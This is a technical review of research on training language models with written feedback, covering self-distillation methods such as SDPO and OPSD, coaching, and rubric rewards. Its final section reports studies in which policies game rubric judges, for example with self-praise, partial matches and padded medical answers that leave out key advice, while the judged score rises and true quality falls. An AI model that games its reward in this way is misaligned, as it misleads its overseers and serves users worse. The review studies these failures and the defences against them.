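In the first stage, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, comments on responses from the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B. In the second, the researchers put a favourable comment before each prompt, such as one praising accurate and concise reasoning, and the policy generates a response meant to match it. GPT-5-nano then comments on that response. If the response is muddled, the policy trains on it paired with the new, critical comment, and so learns to associate muddled responses with criticism rather than praise.

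The policy learned what the comments meant. After the first stage, it solved 68.5% of MATH500 problems when asked for a response that would earn praise, and 17.1% when asked for one that would be called incoherent. The starting model solved 63.8%. A standard instruction-trained version of the same model scored 76% to 78% whichever comment it was given. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74% of the policy's responses contained code, compared with 23% when the comment was praise.

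The method improved answers about as much as GRPO did. The average score on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0% before training to 38.7% with the method and 38.4% with GRPO. The 0.3-point lead means little, since changing how many prompts the policy answered between updates moved the result by 3.4 points. This comparison is fairer than Song and colleagues' in one respect, because GPT-5-nano supplied both the written comments and GRPO's scores.

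The tie doesn't rule out that written feedback could outperform numerical scores, because most of the published example comments are general verdicts, such as "Correct and clear", with no information about how to fix a mistake. Even vaguer comments, in the style of an ordinary user, lowered performance by only another 2.5 points.

The paper's title also overstates what the method does. Although the policy never trained on numbers, they influenced its training data. Luo and colleagues used correctness to choose the initial responses, keeping one right and one wrong answer per prompt, and used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

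Training on praise can also cause problems. Some favourable comments mentioned concision. When these were included in training, short responses earned praise for being short, which led to even shorter ones, and training became unstable. The researchers had to remove comments about length. Length rewards in a weighted sum have a similar problem.

Luo and colleagues also trained a model only to write the critiques, using the same brief comments. Its average on the mathematics tests fell to 9.1%, far below the untrained model's. Song and colleagues' feedback modelling has the same goal but worked well, perhaps because their critiques were more detailed and the policy was also learning from rewards.

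### Comments that improve the reward model

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) keep the scalar reward and use written feedback to make it more accurate. Their method is meant for tasks where experts can judge the work but have time to read only a small part of it. A reward model grades every rollout. From time to time, the expert comments on a sample of recent responses, the researchers use the comments to update the reward model, and training continues.

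The researchers used large Claude models in place of human experts. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research. In both, the reward model started as a copy of the policy's model. The researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took around 100,000 expert gradings and raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans. They then measured how much of that improvement they could recover with methods that needed fewer expert gradings.

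| How the reward model used the expert | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric based on the expert's comments | 35%, with 50 times fewer gradings | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's written gradings | 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

In the first row, the expert still checked the policy occasionally to decide when to stop training. Fine-tuning was clearly the best way to use the comments. Putting a rubric in the reward model's instructions helped with the stories, but for the research plans it was no better than training without the expert's comments.

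For the stories, Ye and Benton also trained a reward model on the expert's scores alone, with as many gradings as the version that recovered the full improvement. It was much less robust than the reward model trained on written gradings, which went 800 steps between updates. Within 200 steps of each update to the scores-only reward model, the policy learned to raise that model's score while the expert's opinion of its stories fell. In another test, the expert's comments alone worked as well as comments and scores together.

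Part of this difference may be because the reward model trained on scores returned a number immediately, while the others wrote out an assessment first. Reasoning before grading generally makes judges more accurate, so a reward model trained only on scores but able to reason might have performed better. The researchers ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. Human experts may also be less consistent than Claude.

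These results better fit the claim that learning from a number is slow than the claim that a number can't express the goal. The policy trained only on scalar rewards throughout, and it reached the full improvement with enough of the expert's scores. The comments, which went to the reward model, reduced the number of expert gradings needed.

### Editing the text and leaving the weights alone

Lee and colleagues used Feedback Descent to revise molecules and prompts without changing the policy or the reward model. In each round, an evaluator compares the new version with the best one so far, picks a winner and explains the choice. The method keeps the winner and adds the explanation to the critiques that guide the next revision.

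Stanford AI Lab reported a 3.8-fold saving in docking calls (simulated binding tests) over REINVENT, but this figure combines the effect of putting feedback into words with the effect of the information it contained. The feedback included chemical properties, results from databases of known compounds and details of each docking, whereas REINVENT learned from a score. The paper's own variations are a better test. The score combines binding strength with how drug-like the molecule is, averaged over six target proteins.

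| Feedback | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full explanations | 9.91 |
| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.17 |
| None | 8.13 |
| Explanations shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |
| REINVENT, for comparison | 8.90 |

Without explanations, the method performed much worse than REINVENT, and telling it only which molecule was better was barely better than giving it no feedback. Wrong explanations were worse than none. Lee and colleagues also tried shuffling only some of the explanations and describe the decline in performance as graceful, but on two of the three proteins they tested, shuffling half hurt performance less than shuffling a quarter, so the individual scores are evidently noisy.

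Feedback Descent did badly in Song and colleagues' comparison. It scored 0.055 on Knights and Knaves, about the same as the untrained model, and 0.42 on MATH500, well below GRPO. A related method that rewrites the prompt also did badly in Ye and Benton's tests, where it recovered none of the possible improvement for the stories and 25% for the research plans. But on LitBench, Feedback Descent scored 8.3 and beat both kinds of GRPO. In Lee and colleagues' own tests, it also beat GRPO by 3 to 21 points on four tasks when it edited the prompts of a question-answering system.

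The difference probably comes from what each task requires. A drug designer needs one good molecule, and a thousand rounds of comments on earlier attempts are all relevant to finding it. A policy that solves logic puzzles has to handle puzzles nobody has commented on. Editing text may have worked for stories because better instructions can bring out a skill the model already has. But an 8-billion-parameter model that solves 6% of the puzzles seems to need a change in its weights.

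## Experiments that use feedback to score each token

A critique often concerns only part of a response, but GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage. Developers can instead use the critique to score each token separately. They can train another model to mark the good and bad passages, or have the policy re-score its own answer after reading the feedback.

### Marking good and bad passages

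*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write a critique of each response and list the passages that deserved praise or blame. Each token in a praised passage received +1, each token in a criticized passage received −1, and the rest received 0. PPO then computed each token's advantage from these scores.

In the paper's example, the critique is that a summary leaves out a character's worry about having a manuscript rejected. GPT-4o marks "200 page unpublished novel" as good and "first time author" as poor. An omission has no tokens to penalise, so the penalty is applied to phrases that are in the summary.

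Wang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write the critiques and lists. This is a *sequence-to-sequence reward model*, which outputs text instead of a score. Other reward models of this type write a corrected response, so training can reward the tokens that the correction keeps and penalise those it changes. On code, the Llama model found 71% of the tokens labelled as poor. On general questions it found only 22%, and fewer than half of the tokens it marked as poor had that label. Even so, Wang and colleagues report that their method outperformed PPO with a single score on summaries, code and question answering.

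### The policy as its own teacher

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues published in January 2026, needs no second model. In their example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The policy writes `range(1, n + 1)`. `range` stops before its second argument, so the output includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n."

The policy then processes the question again with the feedback added and computes the probability of each token in its original answer, without generating a new one. In this second role, the policy is called the *self-teacher*. The table shows invented probabilities for the token after `range(1, n`.

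| Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.10 | log(0.10/0.90) = −2.20 |
| `)` | 0.08 | 0.85 | log(0.85/0.08) = +2.36 |

The update makes the plus sign less likely and the closing bracket more likely. An earlier token such as `return`, with a probability of 0.98 either way, gets an advantage of zero.

The two algorithms differ only in the advantage:

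$$A^{\text{GRPO}}_{i,t} = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)$$

$$A^{\text{SDPO}}_{i,t}(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

Here $f_i$ is the feedback on response $i$, and $v$ is a candidate token at position $t$. This version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, GRPO gives every token in the wrong answers, including `return`, an advantage of −0.25. SDPO's advantage varies with the position and the candidate token. Hübotter and colleagues compute it for the 100 most probable candidates at each position. This adds little to the training time because scoring an existing answer is much faster than generating one.

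If another rollout in the group solved the problem, the self-teacher receives that solution as feedback. Otherwise it receives the error message or failed test. SDPO can therefore also learn when the environment returns only pass or fail, by using a successful attempt as feedback on the failed ones.

The self-teacher's parameters have to change more slowly than the policy's. When Hübotter and colleagues used the current policy as the self-teacher, accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36% and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 49% to 51% with a self-teacher that was updated slowly, and 49% with one frozen at the start of training.

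### What SDPO achieved

The main test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competition programming problems. Training with SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy using a quarter as many generated responses.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that both methods were trained and evaluated on the same 131 problems. Training used half of the test cases for each problem, and evaluation used all of them. The result therefore shows how quickly the policy learned these problems but doesn't show how well it would solve new ones.

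SDPO's lead over GRPO was small with the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size. GRPO did better with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. This makes sense, because SDPO relies on the model's ability to work out from the feedback what it should have written. Mixing in some of GRPO's advantage estimate helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

Hübotter and colleagues also averaged SDPO's token advantages into one number for the whole response. This version still beat GRPO, so part of SDPO's gain came from using more information to compute that number. Results were better when each token had its own advantage, and best when the tokens that the policy could have written but didn't also had advantages.

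A further comparison, after up to 60 training steps, varied what the self-teacher saw:

| Information shown to the self-teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| A correct solution by the policy itself | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 44.5% |

Error messages alone did no better than GRPO, which reached 41.2% after 80 steps. The large gain required successful attempts as well as error messages. Showing the self-teacher the original attempt made it too likely to repeat that attempt.

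On science questions and tool use, the environment returned only pass or fail. The table gives the best accuracy within five hours of training. For GRPO, it shows the better of two versions.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 57.5% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
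| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

GRPO did better than SDPO on biology with both models and on tool use with Olmo. SDPO's average over the whole table is about three points higher, but nearly all of that difference comes from chemistry. Without chemistry, SDPO averages 67.4% and GRPO averages 67.1%.

The clearest evidence that error messages help comes from a different use of SDPO, in which the policy trains on one hard problem until it solves it. On nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for a continuing conversation with the same feedback. Before the first success, there was no correct solution to show the self-teacher, so the policy learned only from the error messages and would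 have learned nothing from a pass/fail reward.

### When the teacher sees a solution

A related method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), shows the self-teacher a reference solution instead of feedback on the policy's answer. This difference matters because a model that can see the solution writes differently from one that has to find it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review limited to mathematics, reports that OPSD and SDPO were proposed within days of each other.

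Kim and colleagues measured this on 100 mathematics problems. They counted ten words that usually express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| Information shown to the model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

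They then trained copies of the model to imitate 800 correct answers of one kind or the other. Training on answers written without help lowered its score on AIME 2024 only slightly, from 55% to 51%. Training on answers written with the full solution in view taught the model to write as if it always had the solution in view, and its score fell to 20%.

SDPO had the same problem when its self-teacher saw full solutions. The same model's AIME accuracy fell by about 40% in relative terms, while GRPO raised it slightly. Removing the reasoning from the solutions reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. A slowly updated self-teacher did more damage than a frozen one, because each more confident policy produced an even more confident teacher.

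To test whether the loss of doubt caused the decline, Kim and colleagues trained another copy with GRPO but gave the ten doubt words a negative advantage, even in correct answers. Its answers became shorter and less accurate. The decline was smaller than with SDPO, and the crude penalty could have done some harm itself, but the test is good evidence that losing these words matters.

The variety of the problems also matters. When trained on up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on them with much shorter answers, but with 512 problems GRPO did better. The chemistry questions on which SDPO did well fall into only six types, so a policy can learn a short routine for each and has less need to express doubt.

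Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found the same decline in five models that write long reasoning before they answer. After OPSD, average accuracy on three mathematics competitions fell by between 1% and 17% in relative terms. Their experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, the worst affected, show that the solution was responsible:

| Teacher | Average accuracy after training |
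|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% |
| Larger model, no solution | 39.2% |
| Larger model, with solution | 35.0% |
| The model itself, with solution | 30.8% |

Scoring every token with a larger model improved performance, but when that model was shown the full solution, its scoring made performance worse. Showing it only the final answer was less harmful.

In one rollout that reached the right answer, the word "but", which began a self-correction, got a log ratio of −12.7, meaning the teacher gave it a probability about 330,000 times lower than the policy did. Kaur and colleagues say that such penalties and the decline occurred together, but don't claim that the penalties caused it. The decline also depended on the length allowed for answers. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models matched or beat the originals, and they fell behind only when the limit allowed long reasoning.

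*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that some policies learn to mention "the given solution" in their answers even when the prompt contains only the question. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjusted the teacher's activations to make it cite the solution less and reconsider more. The policy's rates of both behaviours returned to their original levels, and it became more accurate than after ordinary OPSD.

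### When the teacher sees feedback

An error message doesn't reveal the answer, so it is less likely to make a model overconfident. But the self-teacher has to locate the mistake, and it often can't.

*Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* identified the token on which the policy and the self-teacher disagreed most in programming tasks. In 45% to 71% of cases, this disagreement was largely about text with no effect on the program, such as comments. The token was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases.

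Changing that one token could still help. When the researchers replaced it with the token that the self-teacher preferred and let the policy continue, 9.9% of the programs were correct. Letting the self-teacher write the rest raised this only to 13.3%. The researchers suggest that SDPO may beat GRPO more by steering what the policy writes next than by correcting mistakes where they occur. Some of those programs might also have been correct on an ordinary second try, so the 9.9% may overstate the effect of the swap.

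The self-teacher also does no reasoning before it scores the old answer, because it assigns probabilities as it reads. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that finding an error in reasoning can itself require reasoning.

Scoring more tokens doesn't necessarily help. In *DIAL-OPD* (2026), a small model learned from a larger one that scored its answers. Training on a random 80% of the tokens gave 38.4% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for training on all of them. The useful information may be concentrated in a few tokens. In the rollouts that *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* analysed, 3% of the tokens accounted for 52% of the total disagreement between policy and teacher.

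Developers can limit the harm from bad token scores when an automatic correctness check is available. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) warns that an imperfect teacher can reinforce plausible-looking tokens in a response that is wrong overall. Its method adds GRPO-style advantages from a correctness check to the token scores, and the paper reports better and more stable results than training with either signal alone.

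### A better teacher can make the policy worse

SDPO's formula has a weakness regardless of what information the self-teacher receives. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that a step towards a better teacher can lower the policy's average reward. In its basic form, SDPO minimises the *reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities are from the teacher's. If each complete answer is treated as a single choice, an idealised step is the update that Lu and Jiang analysed, with the answer's log ratio in place of its total score. The average reward therefore rises only if answers with high log ratios also tend to have high rewards.

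Their proof uses three possible answers with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The probabilities below are a new example of the same kind, with a step size of 0.1.

| Answer | Reward | Policy | Teacher | After SDPO's step | After a step straight towards the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 50% | 12.4% | 14% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 60% | 10% | 54.2% | 55% |
| Bad | 0 | 30% | 40% | 33.3% | 31% |
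| Average reward | | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.395 | 0.415 |

The policy gives the mediocre answer much more probability than the teacher does, so SDPO's step sharply reduces that probability. Most of what is removed goes to the bad answer, so the average reward falls even though the teacher is better. With a fixed teacher, enough steps would bring this policy to the teacher's 0.55. In real training, the feedback and the self-teacher keep changing, so the policy is not guaranteed to get there.

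Agrawal and colleagues replace the log ratio with *forward cross-entropy*, which raises each token in proportion to the teacher's probability for it. Under idealised conditions, this moves the policy straight towards the teacher, as in the last column. They extend their criticism to OPSD, but the version that Robert and Qader describe minimises the forward KL divergence. With a fixed teacher, this divergence has the same gradient at each position as forward cross-entropy, so the proof is more of a problem for SDPO than for OPSD.

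A second proof concerns early choices that lead to later disagreement between the policy and the teacher. SDPO compares the two at one position at a time, so it doesn't penalize an early choice for the disagreement that follows. In a two-step example, this kind of update leaves the policy with an average reward of 1/3, while an update that also counts later disagreement raises it to 2/5.

Their own method, DistIL, makes both changes. It is a version of DAgger, an older technique in which a learner acts and an expert shows what it should have done in the situations it reached. After five hours of training on the four science subjects, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench the scores, in the same order, were 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5%. DistIL's lead over SDPO there is small, and Hübotter and colleagues had reported 48.8% for SDPO in a slightly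 different test.

### Choosing what to show the teacher

If full solutions do harm and error messages are hard to interpret, feedback somewhere in between may work better. In an experiment by Robert and Qader, a critic model copied the correct steps of the policy's answer word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. A self-teacher that saw this corrected copy produced a policy 5.3 points more accurate than one trained with the reference solution and 16.1 points more accurate than one trained with GRPO. The corrected copy changed the self-teacher's probabilities only where the policy had gone wrong, not at every token as the reference solution had.

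The corrected copy is also a solution, so correct solutions can't be the problem in themselves. The reference solution also uses its own approach, and the self-teacher then penalises the policy for using a different one. However, a separate critic wrote the corrections and may have contributed knowledge that the policy lacked.

Robert and Qader conclude that extra information helps only if the policy could work it out when it answers. They call this established, but say that their ranking of different kinds of information has only partial support and that nobody has compared them all under the same conditions. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) has since compared 16 versions of the extra information on three agent benchmarks. How much the information helped the teacher solve the task poorly predicted how much the policy learned. The useful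 versions produced a strong signal at the steps where the policy had made mistakes.

The training objective matters too. In *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026), which combines matching the teacher with a reward, the content of the teacher's prompt made little difference. Qwen3-4B scored 77.3% on AIME 2024 with a teacher that saw the full reasoning and 76.8% with one that saw only the final answer.

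The review also describes an experiment in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the share of problems it could solve in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The policy had become more reliable at its usual approach but had lost some of the rarer ones, a loss that average accuracy doesn't show. Robert and Qader advise against using OPSD in production without safeguards, and note that most of the research consists of recent preprints on small models from one family.

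### Coaching where no automatic check exists

SDPO was tested on tasks with right and wrong answers. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to everyday requests, where the only feedback is a model's assessment. In the paper's example, the policy writes a travel guide chapter that calls Morocco, its food and its culture "amazing". A judge would grade the chapter from 1 to 10. The coach uses the same rubric to write general advice, such as to use specific descriptions instead of repeating superlatives. A copy of the starting model, given this advice, scores the policy's response token by token. The policy then trains to match those scores, so it doesn't need advice when it answers users.

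They compared this with GRPO on the judge's grades, using two policies, two feedback models and five tests. Coaching did better in 18 of the 20 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. When Qwen3-8B served as its own coach, its score on new requests from WildChat rose from 78.1 to 80.0, compared with 79.2 for GRPO. On WildBench, another set of real requests, it rose from 17.6 to 21.8, compared with 18.4 for GRPO. All scores are averages of each run's three best checkpoints, which inflates the results for both methods.

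A smaller experiment used Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student, and varied the teacher's input. The IFEval column shows whether the training harmed instruction following, a skill it did not target.

| Training | WildChat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| GRPO on grades | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Teacher reads one of ten stock instructions | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| Teacher reads the full critique | 67.9 | 64.6 |
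| Teacher reads only the rubric | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| Teacher reads the coach's advice | 68.6 | 68.8 |

The rubric alone accounts for most of the WildChat gain, although it contains no feedback on the policy's response. The advantage of general advice is clearer on IFEval, where both the critique and the rubric caused a decline. Ye and colleagues explain that a teacher with an evaluation in its prompt starts to write like a reviewer, and the policy copies that style. When they added the policy's response to the critique, training broke down within a few steps. These failures come from feedback and differ from the overconfidence that solutions cause.

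Ye and colleagues attribute coaching's success to the amount of information in the advice. They calculate that 1,024 tokens of text can hold up to 17,600 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a grade from 1 to 10. They acknowledge that 17,600 bits is a limit on capacity. Thinking Machines estimates about one bit per token, so ordinary text of that length would hold closer to 1,000 bits. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the number of bits explains only part of the result. Choosing one of ten stock instructions also provides at most 3.3 bits, but it raised the WildChat score by 1.5 points, about half as much as the grades did.

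The teacher was the frozen starting model in most runs. Replacing it with the latest policy after each pass through the data raised Qwen3-8B's WildChat score from 80.0 to 80.7, but its IFEval accuracy fell from 83.1% to 74.9%. Mixing in general prompts raised IFEval accuracy to 79.9%.

Developers can also train the coach. In *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026), a coach trained only on mathematics problems with checkable answers gave better advice on text games and on following instructions. Training on tasks with automatic checks could therefore improve a coach's advice on tasks without them.

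## Studies of models that exploit rubric rewards

Each criterion in a rubric adds a requirement but also another way to earn points, so a rubric with many criteria is not necessarily harder to exploit than a single grade. Long training often leads to *over-optimisation*, in which the measured reward keeps rising while independently judged quality falls. The studies so far suggest that the number of criteria matters less than what they check, how accurately the judge applies them, and whether points from easy criteria can make up for failing hard ones.

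### Errors about the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, a paper from the company Scale AI and two universities, work out which errors in a reward do the most damage. If training finds the best balance between the reward $r$ and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, the trained policy is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

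where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the probability of a response with a reward of 1 by about 148 times as much as that of a response with a reward of 0.5. The trained policy therefore writes mostly high-reward responses, and errors in ranking the others hardly matter.

The table applies their formula to three invented rewards, assuming that both the rewards and the true quality of the starting model's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each entry is the chance that a response from the trained policy is truly better than one from the starting model.

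| How the reward ranks responses | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 79% | 90% | 98% |
| Top half in reverse order | 63% | 60% | 52% |

In all three rows, the average reward rises from 0.81 to 0.98 as the penalty weakens. But when the reward misranks the top half, the policy's true quality falls, which is over-optimisation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward mainly needs to distinguish excellent responses from very good ones.

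Rubrics can fail to rank strong responses because these often tie. In one run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight responses eventually got full credit on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between them.

To address this, Zhang and colleagues refine the rubric on such pairs. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone, then compares two strong responses and adds criteria that separate them. In one medical example, two responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Repeating the process with the two highest-scoring responses each time focuses the rubric on the best responses.

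Qwen3-8B-Base was trained with GRPO on a weighted sum of the criteria. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from several strong models. Win rates compare the trained model with Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version of the same base model.

| Rubric | General win rate | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate |
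|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 31.3% | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 31.6% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 33.5% | 48.9% |
| Refined on four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% |

The last rubric also matched GPT-4.1's preferences more often than the first did, with agreement rising from 40.3% to 47.9% on pairs of strong responses and from 66.2% to 69.8% on pairs of weak ones. Ties counted as errors, so 40.3% is not worse than guessing. In longer runs on health and finance, the performance of policies trained with the first rubric soon peaked and then declined quickly. The most refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

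Because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the win rates, the HealthBench scores are more independent evidence. The stronger models' responses may also have added knowledge that the first rubric lacked, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the choice of pairs alone.

### When the scores diverge

Three studies from 2026 tracked an independent measure of quality during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues) used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade the same test responses every 20 steps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues) compared the training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured *coverage*, the score on HealthBench's criteria for each prompt, and *appropriateness*,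 the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on.

| Study | Score that training raised | Independent score | Divergence began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | Training judge: up to 72% | Stronger judge: from 31% to 28% | About step 240 |
| Yang and colleagues, science | Training judge: about 88% late in training | Stronger judge: from 68% to 46% | About step 200 |
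| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine, weaker judge | Training judge: rose almost to the end | HealthBench: from 29.3% to 27.7% | About step 200 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medicine | Coverage: from 26.6% to 32.1% | Appropriateness: from 54.1% to 26.0% | Within 50 steps |

In the first three rows, the independent score falls from its peak during training. In the last, it falls from the untrained model's score.

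All these independent judges are language models. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a constant bias couldn't produce one rising curve and one falling curve, though a judge whose errors change with the policy could. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts and found about as much agreement as other studies report between human graders. But the experts had graded responses from older GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies.

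Rubric rewards don't always produce this pattern. Bansal and colleagues got small gains from adding a rubric to search rewards, and the gains persisted with judges that weren't given the rubric. This may be because an automatic check of the search results supplied most of the reward.

### Failures that come from the judge

If a judge repeatedly makes the same mistake in a response's favor, training makes the responses that trigger it more common. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with two judges. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority 83% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 92%.

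During medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of criteria newly marked as met that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The stronger judge greatly reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Using a larger policy didn't help, since models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise under GPT-4o-mini.

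The judges made three kinds of mistakes, each accounting for roughly a third of the total. Sometimes the judge passed a compound requirement when the response met only part of it. In the bicarbonate rubric, it would pass "shows the steps, then the adjusted dose" when the response shows only the steps. Sometimes it credited a statement the response only implied, such as treating a general call for caution as a warning about overcorrection. And sometimes it accepted the right topic in place of the specific claim, such as any discussion of dosing when the criterion asked for about 150 mEq. A policy can exploit all three by producing text that resembles what the criterion asks for.

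In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced a known bias into the reward to study how a model would exploit it. They added 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. In the instruction-following runs, it began exploiting favoured words around step 116 and self-praise around step 478. It generally exploited features sooner if they already tended to appear in good responses, probably because ordinary training made those features more common.

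On HealthBench, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1%, compared with 47.4% for ordinary training and 42.8% for the untrained model. The bonus was large and artificial, but *OPD Before RL* describes a similar problem that arose without one, in which judges gave high scores to responses that merely claimed to be correct. To address this, the paper makes the judge quote the lines that support each criterion about content.

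Programs can replace the judge on some criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, which trains a model to answer questions about images, a language model extracts a value from the response and a program compares it with the right answer. The extractor can't see the right answer, so it can't copy it, and neither the extractor nor the judge can see the image. The researchers tested this on 1,000 deliberately faulty responses:

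| Set-up | Credit for responses with no final answer | Credit for responses written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Grader sees the image | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Grader sees the right answers | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program checks | 15.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on normal responses was about 95% in every case, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the differences. Across 15 benchmarks, the trained policies averaged 77.7% to 78.2%, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% for policies rewarded only for the final answer. Their scores also usually held up longer during training. Using more criteria seems to have helped, but the method made several changes at once, including setting the reward to zero when an essential criterion fails.

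Another safeguard is to stop training before the panel's score starts to fall. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers dropped when the rubric was removed. This drop reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so it could indicate when to stop without a panel. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its score did not indicate when to stop.

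### Failures that come from the sum

When a reward adds up points across criteria, a policy can collect the easy ones even if the judge is accurate. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Qwen3-4B was trained with a weighted sum of medical criteria as its reward. Given only "My baby has a fever", it wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in the text.

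The researchers could see this incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recomputed the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording alone changed it. A policy could therefore raise its reward by adding a medical term even if it left out the key advice.

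They then trained policies with different versions of the reward:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups that count only if every criterion holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall grade based on the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
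| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

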